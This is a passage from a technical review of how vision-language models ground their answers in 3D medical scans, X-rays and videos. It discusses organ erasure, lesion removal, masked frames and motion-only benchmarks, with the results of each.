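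A score below 49.4% therefore does not prove that a model did not use the scan, since it may have used the scan and still been unable to measure a hippocampus or infer a clinical rating. The evidence for a grounding failure would be stronger if the model could not answer a question that people can answer from the images, or if its answer stayed the same when the relevant evidence changed.

NeuroQA's quality checks also found a problem with answers taken from reports. For 220 brain tumours confined to one side, the side named in the report matched the image only 49% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Abbasi and colleagues suspect that the reports and image files followed different conventions, and they removed the affected questions. CT-SpatialVQA uses other data and may not have this problem, but an audit that compares questions only with reports could not detect it.

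Text shortcuts are much larger in some older benchmarks. Abbasi and colleagues answered questions without the images in two ways, by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro and by giving the most common answer to each question template. The higher of the two scores was 52.0% on a sample of 5,000 questions from M3D, the benchmark on which MedGemma 1.5 did better with fewer visual tokens, compared with 25% for guessing. On 3D-RAD, a chest CT benchmark, the higher score was 68.6%, compared with 45.1% for guessing.

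### Whether more slices help

A model that can combine evidence from across a scan should benefit from seeing more of the scan. In *MedScribe*, Orlando, Papotti and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and MedGemma 1.5 between 16 and 128 separate axial slices from each CT-RATE scan and had them write a report. A classifier then identified which of 18 abnormalities each report mentioned. The table gives F1, here on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the abnormalities.

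| Slices | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MedGemma 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.225 | 0.075 |
| 32 | 0.221 | 0.090 |
| 64 | 0.240 | 0.084 |
| 128 | 0.258 | 0.099 |

Both models did best with 128 slices, the largest number tested. But using eight times as many slices raised Gemini's score by only 0.033, and neither model improved with every increase. In the study's main results, Gemini scores 0.23 in what appears to be the same 128-slice setting. That score differs from its 128-slice score in this test by almost as much as the gain from adding slices.

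Even a clear gain from adding slices would not prove that the model integrates them, because the gain could come from a single added slice that shows a small nodule. In a scan covering 30 centimetres of the chest, 16 slices leave gaps of almost two centimetres, while 128 slices reduce the gaps to just over two millimetres.

*Beyond Medical Diagnostics* (Trinh, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that giving models more slices lowered their overall scores. Its benchmark, SpatialMed, has 8,864 multiple-choice questions about the direction, size and volume of organs and tumours. A program computed the measurements behind the answers from outlines of each structure in the scan. To remove questions that general knowledge could answer, the researchers tested three language models on the questions without images and discarded any that at least two models got right.

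They then compared two ways of showing a scan, using questions that random guessing would answer correctly 25% of the time. In one, the model received three slices at right angles to each other: an axial slice, a coronal slice (the body seen from the front) and a sagittal slice (seen from the side). In the other, it received 20 axial slices tiled into a single image, called a montage.

| Model | All questions, 3 slices | All questions, montage | Direction, 3 slices | Direction, montage |
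|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% | 35.9% | 42.5% | 57.1% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 52.7% | 51.4% | 51.6% | 44.3% |
| HealthGPT-XL32 | 62.4% | 41.7% | 57.8% | 57.1% |

Resolution probably explains part of the difference from the MedScribe result. Orlando and colleagues' models received each slice as a separate image, whereas each slice in a 20-slice montage occupies only about a twentieth of the image. HealthGPT's results fit this explanation. The montage reduced its accuracy on questions about size and shape from 70.0% to 41.4%, but hardly affected its accuracy on questions about direction, which require only a rough idea of where an organ is. InternVL's results fit less well, since it did slightly better on size and shape with the montage.

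The choice of planes also affects how hard a question is. A coronal slice shows directly whether one organ is above another, whereas a model given a montage of axial slices has to infer this from the order of the tiles. The three-slice layout can therefore make a question easier by removing the need to combine slices. GPT-5.4 scored almost 15 points higher on direction questions with the montage, which suggests that it may be able to combine tiles when a question requires it. However, the gain may instead have come from the montage including organs that the three slices missed.

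The tasks also differ in how much searching they leave to the model. A report may have to mention a finding anywhere in the chest, so the input should cover all of it. A SpatialMed question names the structure it is about. According to the study's main text, the three slices pass through the centre of that structure, which the researchers calculated from the structure's outline. According to the appendix, however, the slices pass through the centre of the whole scan. If the main text is right, the model did not have to find the relevant slices itself.

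Patel and Liu (2026), in *Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI*, show that giving a model more slices can reduce its visual input. They gave MedGemma-27B two examinations of the same patient, first as 8 separate slices per scan and then as 48 slices in montages. MedGemma resizes every image to the same dimensions, so its visual tokens fell from 13,792 to 5,172 per pair of examinations. Its ability to report changes between the examinations stayed almost the same. So did that of Qwen3-VL-8B, which kept the montages near their original resolution and received more than four times as many tokens as it had with separate slices.

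These experiments don't settle how well today's best general models read whole scans, because GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are older than the leading models of late 2026, and GPT-5.4 received only three slices or a montage. The scans do seem to contain the evidence that Gemini 2.5 Flash missed. Myronenko and colleagues report that NV-Reason-CT, the specialised model that keeps the coordinates of every visual token, reaches an F1 of 0.592 for its reports on CT-RATE. That is more than twice Gemini's best score, although the two evaluations differ in detail. They trained NV-Reason-CT on other scans from the same collection, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its 3D design.

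### Reasoning traces written from reports

A model's explanation of its answer may not show what information it used. On SpatialMed, Trinh and colleagues judged most of the models' explanations to be hallucinated, and some correct answers came with wrong explanations. *CORTEX* (Malik, Hashmi and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset for training and evaluating models that explain their reading of a chest CT step by step.

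Each of the 76,160 reasoning traces in CORTEX has four stages: understanding the task, describing what is visible, weighing possible diagnoses, and giving the answer. Five language models wrote about 1.9 million candidate traces, working from the question, the correct answer and the radiologist's report. GPT-5.4-mini scored the candidates on five criteria, such as whether the observations were accurate and whether the reasoning followed from them, and the researchers kept the best-scoring trace for each question. Three radiologists then marked 1,000 of the selected traces as correct or incorrect and agreed with one another 93% of the time.

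None of the five models received the scan. The "visual observation" stage of each trace describes findings in the first person, as a radiologist would, but its content comes from the radiology report. Malik and colleagues treat the report as a faithful substitute for the scan and propose generating future traces from the images. They have not yet trained or tested a model on CORTEX, so its effect on grounding is unknown. A model trained on it could learn to write convincing descriptions of a scan without relying more on the scan.

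Scoring each stage separately could still help locate errors, for example by distinguishing a missed nodule from a correct observation followed by a bad inference. But in about half the cases, the report includes the patient's history, and CORTEX adds it to the question. Radiologists use such information, but it can give away the likely answer, so evaluations with CORTEX would need a baseline without the scan. CORTEX also uses CT-RATE's public validation scans and assigns 80% of its data to training. The MedScribe and NV-Reason-CT studies test on those validation scans, so a model trained on CORTEX would need a different test set.

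### Comparing a scan with an earlier one

Questions that compare a scan with a follow-up appear to be a natural test of whether models combine information, because detecting a change should require both scans. NeuroQA includes a small number of these questions, and the best models scored 57.4% on them. Most have yes/no answers, so this score is not far above guessing.

Patel and Liu trained a model called BrainDiff to write a report on a current brain MRI from that scan, an earlier scan, and the earlier report with its statements about change removed. To find out which inputs mattered, they also trained versions without one or both scans.

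One of their two measures, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), captures agreement with the radiologist on whether anything was new, worse, better or resolved. Guessing gives 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. The other, AUC, is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen case of worsening as worse than a randomly chosen case of improvement. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Input | Kinds of change (MCC) | Worse or better (AUC) |
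|---|---|---|
| Both scans and earlier report | 0.236 | 0.714 |
| Current scan and earlier report | 0.226 | 0.646 |
| Earlier report only | 0.158 | not measured |

With only the earlier report, the model reached two thirds of the full model's MCC, presumably by learning which conditions tend to progress. Adding the current scan brought it close to the full model's score, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Most of the model's apparent ability to compare scans, as measured by MCC, therefore doesn't require the earlier scan.

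The earlier scan did help the model tell worsening from improvement. When the researchers swapped the two scans, the full model's AUC fell from 0.714 to 0.409, below chance. The version trained on the current scan alone fell only to 0.532 when it received the earlier scan instead. If the full model had used only the scan in second position, its AUC should also have fallen to about chance. Its lower score suggests that it was comparing the scans and that the swap often reversed its conclusion, much as playing videos backwards led Tarsier to the wrong option. A complete reversal would have given an AUC of about 0.29, but the earlier report stayed the same, which may have limited the effect.

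General models without this training did much worse. On the internal test set, Qwen3-VL-8B reached an MCC of at most 0.139 and MedGemma-27B 0.090, compared with 0.266 for BrainDiff. MedGemma 1.5 scored 0.024. On another measure, which rates agreement from 0 to 1, MedGemma 1.5 scored 0.988 when the radiologist had reported no change and 0.340 when the radiologist had reported a change. A model that nearly always reports stability would produce the same pattern, and it would look accurate in a clinic where most patients are stable.

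Common ways of scoring reports can miss such errors. Patel and Liu used RadGraph-XL F1, which measures overlap in the findings two reports mention, to compare faithful paraphrases with reports that described the change wrongly. The wrong reports scored higher more than 99% of the time because they kept more of the original wording. Patel and Liu's own measure, which produced the scores above, handles change better, but they trained it on labels from a language model. No radiologist has checked the language model's labels for brain MRI, although its labels for chest X-rays agree closely with radiologist-verified ones.

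A wrong report also does not always mean the model failed to detect the change. Patel and Liu compared the reports with the probabilities that BrainDiff assigned to sentences such as "interval worsening" and "interval improvement". After five rounds of training, the probabilities distinguished worsening from improvement with an AUC of 0.776, compared with 0.647 for the written reports. By the end of training, the two AUCs were almost equal, at 0.711 and 0.714, because the reports had improved and the probabilities had become less accurate.

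## What happens when an organ or lesion is removed from a scan

Researchers can test what a model's answer about a scan depended on by changing one part of the scan and asking the same question again. If the model still reports a kidney mass after they erase the kidneys, its answer did not depend on the kidneys.

An edited scan, like a shuffled video, can change a model's output simply because it is unfamiliar. The researchers therefore make a similar edit to an irrelevant part of another copy and count only the difference between the two effects.

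### A kidney mass without kidneys

In *ORGANIC-3D*, Liu, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used this idea both to test CT models and to train a new one. In one example, they ask "Is there a mass in the right kidney?" about a patient who has one. They then erase both kidneys and ask again. This removes the evidence for the mass, so the probability of "yes" should fall. In another copy of the scan they erase only the stomach, which leaves the mass visible, so the answer should stay the same.

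Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 on the original scan, 0.30 with the kidneys erased and 0.85 with the stomach erased (invented numbers). Erasing the kidneys lowers the probability by 0.60 and erasing the stomach lowers it by 0.05, so 0.55 of the drop depends on the kidneys. If the probability had fallen to 0.30 both times, the difference between the two drops would be zero, and both would be due only to the editing.

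A confident "no" would also be wrong for the scan without kidneys, because erasing them from the image isn't evidence that the patient has no kidney mass. A model with no evidence should base its answer on how common kidney masses are.

The erasure itself is simple. For a scan $V$ and a set of organs $U$,

$$\mathcal{E}_U(V) = V \odot (1 - M_U) + (c + \epsilon)\,M_U$$

The mask $M_U$ is 1 inside the organs and within a 2 mm margin around them, and 0 elsewhere. The fill $c$ is the density of fat (−100 Hounsfield units) or soft tissue (40), and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Liu and colleagues left out ten findings defined by size or shape, such as an enlarged heart, presumably because the filled region keeps the organ's outline.

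This edit removes the organ from every slice at once, so it tests grounding rather than integration. To test integration, a study would have to erase a finding from some slices and leave it in others, and none of the studies in this section does that.

### How CT encoders respond

Liu and colleagues ran their tests on eleven public encoders that match scans with text. An encoder of this kind gives no written answer, so its score for a finding is how much better the scan matches "There is a mass" than "No mass". Besides organ erasure, there were three tests:

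- **Matched patients** are pairs who differ in one finding but agree on every other label taken from their reports. The patient with the finding should score higher. This test needs no editing, and a model can't pass it by inferring one labelled finding from another.
- **Lesion replacement** fills a lesion that an expert has outlined with normal tissue from the same organ. The control is the same edit in a healthy part of that organ.
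- **Left-right swaps** leave the scan alone and change the sentence, for example from "in the left pleural space" to "in the right pleural space". The true sentence should match better. Guessing gives 50%.

The table shows results on CT-RATE. AUC measures how well an encoder separates scans with a finding from scans without it, and is given in percent, so guessing gives 50. The erasure column shows how many points of AUC the encoder loses when the relevant organ is removed from the scan, minus the loss when a control organ is removed.

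| Encoder | Classification (AUC) | Matched patients (AUC) | Lost to organ erasure | Correct side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT-CLIP | 73.2 | 65.5 | 1.9 | 55.2% |
| COLIPRI | 82.2 | 77.8 | 10.5 | 51.0% |
| ItemizedCLIP | 82.7 | 76.2 | 11.8 | 65.7% |
| COLIPRI, fine-tuned on the same data as ORGANIC-3D | 86.4 | 81.2 | 12.1 | 52.7% |
| ORGANIC-3D | 87.7 | 82.5 | 28.5 | 76.9% |

Among earlier public encoders, ItemizedCLIP is the best at telling left from right, scoring 66%. COLIPRI classifies findings almost as well as ItemizedCLIP but identifies the side no better than chance.

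COLIPRI's erasure score is also low. Its AUC is about 32 points above chance, and erasing the relevant organ removes only about a third of that margin. Other labelled findings explain little of the rest, because matching patients on them lowers the AUC by just 4.4 points. The remainder may come from unlabelled signs outside the organ, such as a disease's effects on neighbouring tissue. A radiologist might use some of those signs too, so a low erasure score is not always a fault.

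A model's design can also cause a large drop in AUC after erasure. For each organ, RADAR+ uses only the region inside a mask that a segmentation program draws at test time. On abdominal scans from the Merlin dataset, the published version has a classification AUC of 83.9 and loses 20.3 points after erasure, nearly as much as ORGANIC-3D (21.3). But RADAR+ treats the two kidneys as one class, and in one case it detected a tumour in the right kidney while its evidence map highlighted the left.

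### Training a model to depend on the organ

The ORGANIC-3D encoder starts from COLIPRI, which divides a scan into a grid of 24 × 24 × 24 patches. Liu and colleagues added 144 learned queries that collect information from all the patches. Each of 16 organ groups has eight queries, and the other 16 queries cover the whole scan. The left and right lungs are separate groups, as are the left and right kidneys. When a report sentence is about the left kidney, training compares it only with the tokens from the left kidney's queries.

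They then added four losses, which are penalties that training tries to reduce. The main one uses two edited copies of a scan, $V^{t}$ without the finding's organ and $V^{c}$ without a control organ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ev}} = \rho\big(\ell_f(V^{t}) - b_f\big) + \rho\big(\ell_f(V^{c}) - \ell_f(V)\big)$$

Here $\ell_f$ is the score for finding $f$, $b_f$ is its base rate, and $\rho$ grows with the size of the difference. The first term pulls the score towards the base rate when the organ is removed, and the second keeps the score unchanged when the control organ is removed.

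Of the other three losses, one mirrors a scan and penalises the encoder unless the mirrored scan matches the sentence with left and right swapped better than the original sentence. Another penalises the encoder when a patient with a finding scores below the matched patient without it. The last rewards each organ's queries for attending to patches inside that organ.

For written answers, Liu and colleagues froze this encoder and passed its 144 tokens to a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B. Ordinary training on yes/no answers can succeed without the scan, so they added a penalty that can't be avoided that way:

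$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dep}} = \sum_{V' \in \{V_j,\, V^{t}\}} \max\big(0,\, 1 - d(V')\big) + 0.5\,\lvert d(V^{c})\rvert$$

$V_j$ is the matched patient's scan, and $d(V')$ is how much the log-probability of the correct answer falls when $V'$ replaces the patient's own scan. The first part is zero only if that answer is at least 2.7 times as probable on the patient's own scan as on either alternative. The second part penalises any change after a control organ is removed. Another loss directs the language model's attention to the relevant organ's tokens. The model also learns to list its findings before writing a report.

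The queries and the matching of sentences to organs raised left-right accuracy on CT-RATE from 52.7% to 74.9%, and the four encoder losses added only two points. On abdominal scans, the losses did not improve accuracy, which was 63.8%, compared with 57.8% for the best earlier encoder. With the losses, erasure lowered AUC on CT-RATE by 28.5 points instead of 13.5, while classification performance barely changed (87.5 to 87.7).

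The effect on written answers was even larger. The next table shows the share of correctly reported findings that each model stopped reporting when the organ containing them was removed, minus the share it stopped reporting when a control organ was removed instead. ReXGroundingCT consists of CT-RATE scans on which experts have outlined the lesions.

| Model | CT-RATE | Merlin | ReXGroundingCT |
|---|---|---|---|
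| CT-CHAT | 11.0% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 28.6% | 17.9% | 28.9% |
| OmniCT | 57.7% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| NV-Reason-CT | 67.4% | 46.4% | 65.2% |
| ORGANIC-3D without the added losses | 30.7% | 46.6% | 39.1% |
| ORGANIC-3D | 96.8% | 96.2% | 98.9% |

Among earlier models, OmniCT has the highest figure, at 69%. NV-Reason-CT and ORGANIC-3D answer questions about intact CT-RATE scans equally well (both have an AUC of 86.3), so their accuracy doesn't show that they respond differently to erasure.

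### Removing the slices that show a tumour

A cruder edit is to delete every slice that shows the disease. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) did this with brain MRI scans of 90 patients. Half had glioblastoma (a tumour that starts in the brain) and half had a metastasis from a cancer elsewhere. Two neuroradiologists had outlined the tumour and the swelling around it. The models had to choose between the two diagnoses, or answer "unsure" if the images were insufficient.

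With the complete contrast-enhanced T1 scans, all four models gave a definite diagnosis at least 96% of the time. After the researchers removed the slices with tumour or swelling, the models still did so in many cases:

| Model | Contrast-enhanced T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 76.1% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.9% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 31.1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.7% | 10.0% |

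A neuroradiologist read 30 of the reduced scans without being told the diagnosis and answered "unsure" every time. So the definite answers were probably not based on subtle signs in the remaining slices.

Liu and colleagues cite this study as evidence that models keep their diagnosis after the lesion is removed, but it measured whether a model still gave any diagnosis, even a different one. The question also implies that the patient has one of the two tumours, which encourages guessing. When Khoramfar and colleagues told GPT-5.4 more explicitly to answer "unsure" without sufficient evidence, its rate on the T1 scans fell from 26.7% to 20.0%. They did not delete an equal number of tumour-free slices for comparison, so some of the "unsure" answers may be due to the shorter scan rather than the missing tumour.

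Their other experiments suggest that many of the diagnoses were unstable to begin with. Reversing the order of the slices changed between 6% and 49% of the answers, depending on the model and type of scan. Naming metastasis before glioblastoma in the prompt changed MedGemma's answer for 59% of the T1 scans and 68% of the T2 scans, although the images were identical.

### Textbook anatomy and stock reports

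One source of answers that the scan doesn't support is the model's knowledge of normal anatomy. The low scores on CT-SpatialVQA could not establish this, but flipping the images can. Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Your other Left!*, randomly rotated and mirrored abdominal CT slices and asked questions such as "Is the left kidney below the stomach?" All four models they tested scored about 50%, the score expected from guessing.

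On left-right questions, 50.6% of GPT-4o's answers were correct for the image, but 75.7% would have been correct for a body with textbook anatomy. The researchers then put letters on the two organs. GPT-4o scored about 60% when the question named both the organs and the letters, and over 85% when it named only the letters. The model could read the positions, but naming the organs made it less accurate. Janus Pro and Llama 3.2 showed no such preference for textbook anatomy. They also did poorly with markers on a blank white image, so their problem was more basic. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025.

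When writing reports, models can fall back on a standard text. Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026) call this template collapse in *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*. CT-CHAT wrote the same normal report for 28.9% of the CT-RATE test scans, and another model, SAMF, did so for 20.8%. The most repeated text in the radiologists' reports covered 0.8%. The four models they tested mentioned 0% to 9% of the rarest findings that were present and 19% to 30% of the most common ones. A model that writes the same text for so many patients cannot be responding to much in their scans, which fits CT-CHAT's very low withdrawal rate in the erasure test.

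Maye-Lasserre and colleagues compared three encoders of increasing quality. A simple classifier on top of them improved from an F1 of 0.385 to 0.512, but a language model trained to write reports from the same encoders stayed between 0.184 and 0.193. The encoder was therefore not the main obstacle. Its output contained information about the findings, but training on report text only weakly rewarded the language model for using it, because most findings are absent from most scans and standard phrases are usually right.

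Their remedy, CLarGen, uses a classifier instead of the language model to detect 18 kinds of finding. A search retrieves reports of similar cases, and a language model writes the text without receiving the scan. F1 rose to 0.486, and the reports mentioned 63% of the rarest findings. But the reports contain more false alarms than CT-CHAT's (precision 0.405 against 0.493), and they can be no better grounded in the scan than the classifier's output.

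### Swapping and masking chest X-rays

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (June 2026), Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues did a similar audit of eight open systems, using single X-rays and 2,548 yes/no questions. For questions about whether a finding was present, they replaced the X-ray with one from another patient whose label for that finding was either the same or the opposite.

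LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question. Three other VLMs (Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma 1.5) changed 48% to 54% of their correct answers when a new X-ray reversed the correct answer, and 22% to 26% when the correct answer stayed the same. These three models use the image, but they kept about half of their original answers when the new X-ray made those answers wrong.

The audit also includes an image classifier that receives no text, and it kept 40% of its correct answers. Much of this persistence can therefore come from misreading X-rays rather than from the wording of the question.

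The researchers also covered the region where a radiologist had marked the finding. As a control, they covered a region of equal size elsewhere, usually at the mirrored position. The table gives the share of correct answers that changed.

| Model | Marked region covered | Equal region elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 1.5 | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% |

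Without the control column, Qwen3-VL would seem to depend on the marked region far more than it does. The low figures in the first column aren't necessarily failures, because evidence for many findings extends beyond the marked region. When two radiologists read 100 of these X-rays with the region covered, they changed 38% and 13% of their correct answers, so they would also fail a benchmark that required every answer to change.

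### Whether a model notices the missing finding or the edit

These results depend on the quality of the edits. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) examines them most thoroughly. It uses single images, including colonoscopy frames, X-rays, ultrasound images, and MRI and CT slices. An image-editing model replaces the lesion with plausible tissue. As a control, the researchers make the same kind of edit to an identically shaped patch away from the lesion, which stays visible.

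One study tested nine commercial models, including Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so its results are more current than most in this field. The models still reported the finding on 41% to 62% of 219 images from which the researchers had erased it. They never reported it on a blank grey image, so the question alone was not enough to prompt a "yes".

Some of those reports may have been right, because an erasure can leave part of a lesion behind. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist examined 36 of the erased images without knowing which had been edited, and still saw the finding in 16. On the 20 they judged clear, the nine models reported it 43% of the time. That supports the main result, but the check used few images and only one specialist for each type of image. The models also falsely reported lesions in unedited images that had none, at rates of 9% to 31%.

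Gurram and colleagues then trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on edited images, which raises the opposite worry: it might say "absent" whenever it detects editing. It reported the finding on only 9.6% of the erased images. The control edit rules out the simplest version of the worry, since the model denied the lesion on just 14.6% of images edited elsewhere. That leaves the possibility that it reacts to editing at the site of the lesion. To test this, the researchers varied how much of the lesion they removed, using a version of the model from an earlier stage of training:

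| Edit | Lesion denied |
|---|---|
| Region elsewhere filled | 4.2% |
| Ring around the intact lesion filled | 7.7% |
| Lesion erased, then its pixels pasted back | 7.0% |
| Half of the lesion erased | 19.6% |
| Whole lesion erased | 86.7% |

The answers depend mostly on whether the lesion is present. Editing only the ring with an unfamiliar tool raised the share of answers denying the lesion from 12.6% to 20.3%, so traces of editing also have some influence.

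None of these controls shows that the training helps with real images. To test this, Gurram and colleagues took pairs of unedited frames from the same colonoscopy video, one with a polyp and one without, and measured how much more often a model reported no polyp on the frame without one. The difference for MedScope-4B was 24 percentage points both before and after its training, while Gemini 4 Argon's was 47. In a further comparison, training on unedited frames raised the difference from 21 points to 56. Training on edited images alone raised it only to 22, and adding edited images to the unedited frames gave no further improvement.

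ORGANIC-3D needs the same scrutiny, because a kidney-shaped patch of uniform fat is much less natural than Gurram and colleagues' edits. Results for the control organ show that the model doesn't withdraw findings after every edit. But a model could pass by checking whether the organ named in the question is blank, and the training rewards that check. Liu and colleagues report that the strong response persists when they fill the organ with water or with its own median density, so it doesn't depend on one particular filling, although the organ is blank in all these tests.

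Lesion replacement is a better test, because the organ stays in place and the training did not include this edit. The ORGANIC-3D encoder's score dropped more for the lesion than for the control region in 74.9% of chest cases, compared with 68.4% for the ordinary fine-tuned encoder and 50% for guessing. For abdominal tumours, the two encoders scored 70.7% and 70.1%. ORGANIC-3D's advantage was much smaller on this test than on organ erasure.

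Comparing matched pairs of real patients tests the model without edited scans. On CT-RATE, the added losses raised the VLM's AUC on these pairs from 76.1 to 82.8, and its withdrawal rate after erasure from 31% to 97%. Most of the AUC gain (to 80.4) came from the loss that directs attention to the right organ, before the model had trained on erased scans. The 96–99% figure is therefore strong evidence that the model checks the organ it is asked about, but much weaker evidence that it has become better at detecting disease there.

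## Videos in which no single frame holds the answer

Organ erasure tests only grounding, but video researchers have tested integration directly by building clips in which no single frame is enough to answer the question. In some clips, each frame shows only a small part of the evidence. In others, the evidence is in how the frames change. A model that relies on a single frame should fail on both kinds.

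### A picture cut into strips

*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* includes one such test in its benchmark, REVEAL. The test uses clips from NExT-QA, a collection of everyday videos with multiple-choice questions. Sethuraman and colleagues divided each frame into 128 vertical strips and replaced the frame with four masked copies. Each copy shows 24 strips, about 19% of the picture, on a black background. The visible strips change from copy to copy, so the four copies together show three quarters of the frame. It takes six masked frames to show all 128 strips, so the missing ones appear in copies of the next frame, which usually looks almost the same.

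The main measure is the share of originally correct answers that survive the masking:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{questions answered correctly on both versions}}{\text{questions answered correctly on the original}}$$

The results are for 196 questions about how events relate in time. The options include "Cannot determine from the video", but the last column below comes from a separate run without that option. Questions that a model could not answer in the first place don't count against it.

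| | Original | Masked | Success rate | Masked, no opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 92% | 97% | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 8% | 11% | 40% |
| GPT-5-nano | 57% | 19% | 35% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 45% | 6% | 11% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54% | 6% | 8% | 6% |

On 183 questions about spatial relations, Gemini fell from 82% to 16%, and people fell from 94% to 86%.

Much of Gemini's drop in score seems to come from choosing "cannot determine". Without that option, its score on the questions about time fell from 80% to 40%, rather than to nearly zero. NExT-QA questions normally have five options, so guessing would give about 20%. Gemini evidently got some help from the masked frames or from the wording of the questions.

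The Qwen scores are harder to explain. A model that had lost all visual information would score at chance, yet both Qwen models scored 6% even when they had to choose an answer. Sethuraman and colleagues attribute this to an especially severe failure to integrate. But a score so far below chance suggests that the masked frames also disrupted the models' answers in some other way.

The models also received very different numbers of frames: 24 per second for Gemini, 75 in total for GPT-5-nano and 64 in total for the open models. In a 30-second clip, 64 frames are almost half a second apart, so six of them span more than two seconds. A person can cross the room in that time, so the strips no longer fit together into one picture. The low scores of the open models may therefore reflect sparse sampling as much as weak integration. This explanation fits Gemini less well because its frames were much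 closer together.

People have an advantage that has little to do with reasoning. Human vision briefly retains each image in a fast sequence, so the strips merge into a picture. This depends on the layout, and when the strips were horizontal instead of vertical, people answered only 20% of the questions correctly and the open models 0%. The human sample is also small, with 25 masked questions according to the main text, and the five annotators had already answered the same questions on the intact clips.

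REVEAL has no single-frame baseline for this test, so it is unclear how many of the original questions required several frames. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes one for its own benchmark, DyBench. The videos come in pairs, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both, which would happen 13.3% of the time by chance. One model scored 58.1% with the full videos, 13.2% with shuffled frames, 7.4% with a single frame and 1.1% with the text alone. These scores are much stronger evidence than the question design alone that the questions require several frames in the correct order.

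### Four quarters in sequence or in a grid

Videos made of thin strips on black are unlike anything in ordinary training data, so the models may have failed because the input was strange. To test this, Sethuraman and colleagues cut still pictures into quarters and showed the quarters either one after another, as a four-frame video, or together in a two-by-two grid. They chose pictures that could not be understood from any single quarter. Some had different animals in different corners, and others had a word written across the centre.

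| | Quarters in sequence | Quarters in a grid |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 6 | 54 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 2 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4 | 48 |

The scores are out of 100. The models can often read the word or name the animals when everything is in one image, so poor recognition doesn't explain most of their failures on the sequence. Internal measurements of Qwen2.5-VL suggest that its image encoder doesn't relate one pair of frames to the next.

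Sethuraman and colleagues argue that unfamiliar input would have lowered both scores. This doesn't follow, because arranging the quarters in a grid restores an ordinary picture, while a video of four quarter-pictures is still unusual. A stricter control would keep the quarters in one image but separate them or put them in the wrong places. The mosaic also uses new still pictures rather than the masked videos, so it can't show how much of Gemini's fall from 74% to 8% came from failing to combine information across frames.

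### Shapes that only motion reveals

Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Time Blindness*, removed all recognisable content from the individual frames. Their benchmark, SpookyBench, has 451 videos of moving black and white dots. To hide a word or an object, they start from its outline and compute each pixel of frame $t$ as

$$F_t(x,y) = \begin{cases} N_1(x,\; y+vt) & \text{inside the outline} \\ N_2(x,\; y-vt) & \text{outside it} \end{cases}$$

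$N_1$ and $N_2$ are fixed patterns of random dots, and $v$ is the speed. The dots inside the outline drift one way and those outside drift the other. A paused frame looks like noise, but the shape stands out when the video plays. In a third group of videos, which show moving scenes, only the dots within a chosen range of depths move.

Six people identified 98% of the hidden words, objects and scenes. Every model scored 0%, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B. The models had to name the content in their own words, so they could not score by picking an option at random.

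Low frame rates could explain some of these 0% scores. When Upadhyay and colleagues lowered the frame rate, human accuracy fell from about 95% at 20 frames per second to 59% at 10, 13% at 5 and 0% at 1, which is the default rate for Gemini models. But GPT-4o and three small Qwen models scored 0% even at up to 30 frames per second, so a higher frame rate alone was not enough for them.

Training two open models on 400 of the videos didn't help either. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the architecture cannot process this kind of information, but 400 examples are few for learning a new visual skill, so the experiment shows only that a little training is not enough.

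In a further test, GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-7B could often recognise a shape once another program had compared the frames for them. The researchers used optical flow, a standard method that estimates how each part of an image moves between frames, to find the boundaries between the two directions of motion, and drew these boundaries onto the noisy frames. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 0% to 59%, and Qwen2-VL-7B's rose to 52%. GPT-4o recognised 83% of the objects and 56% of the words, but only 4% of the moving scenes, where the computed outlines were fragmented.

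Newer models have the same difficulty. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time*, hid words, rotating objects and human actions among moving dots, and offered six possible answers for each three-second clip. People scored 99.6%. Ten models, tested as agents that watched the clips in a web browser, scored 14% to 17%, about the same as guessing. However, these agents worked from screenshots, which capture motion poorly.

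The researchers therefore also gave the models ten frames per second directly. The table compares these results with those from a version without the moving background.

| Model | Full clips, all types | No background: words | No background: objects | No background: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0% | 100% | 72.0% | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.7% | 100% | 76.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.2% | 100% | 77.0% | 33.0% |

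Removing the background makes the words easy to read, even in a single frame. The perfect scores therefore show that the models understood the task, but don't show whether they could combine frames. The human actions remain hard even without a background, because each frame shows only a few dots marking the body's joints, and one frame gives little indication of what the body is doing. Of the tests in the table, this one comes closest to measuring whether models can combine frames when nothing is camouflaged, and the scores are only 10 to 16 points above chance.

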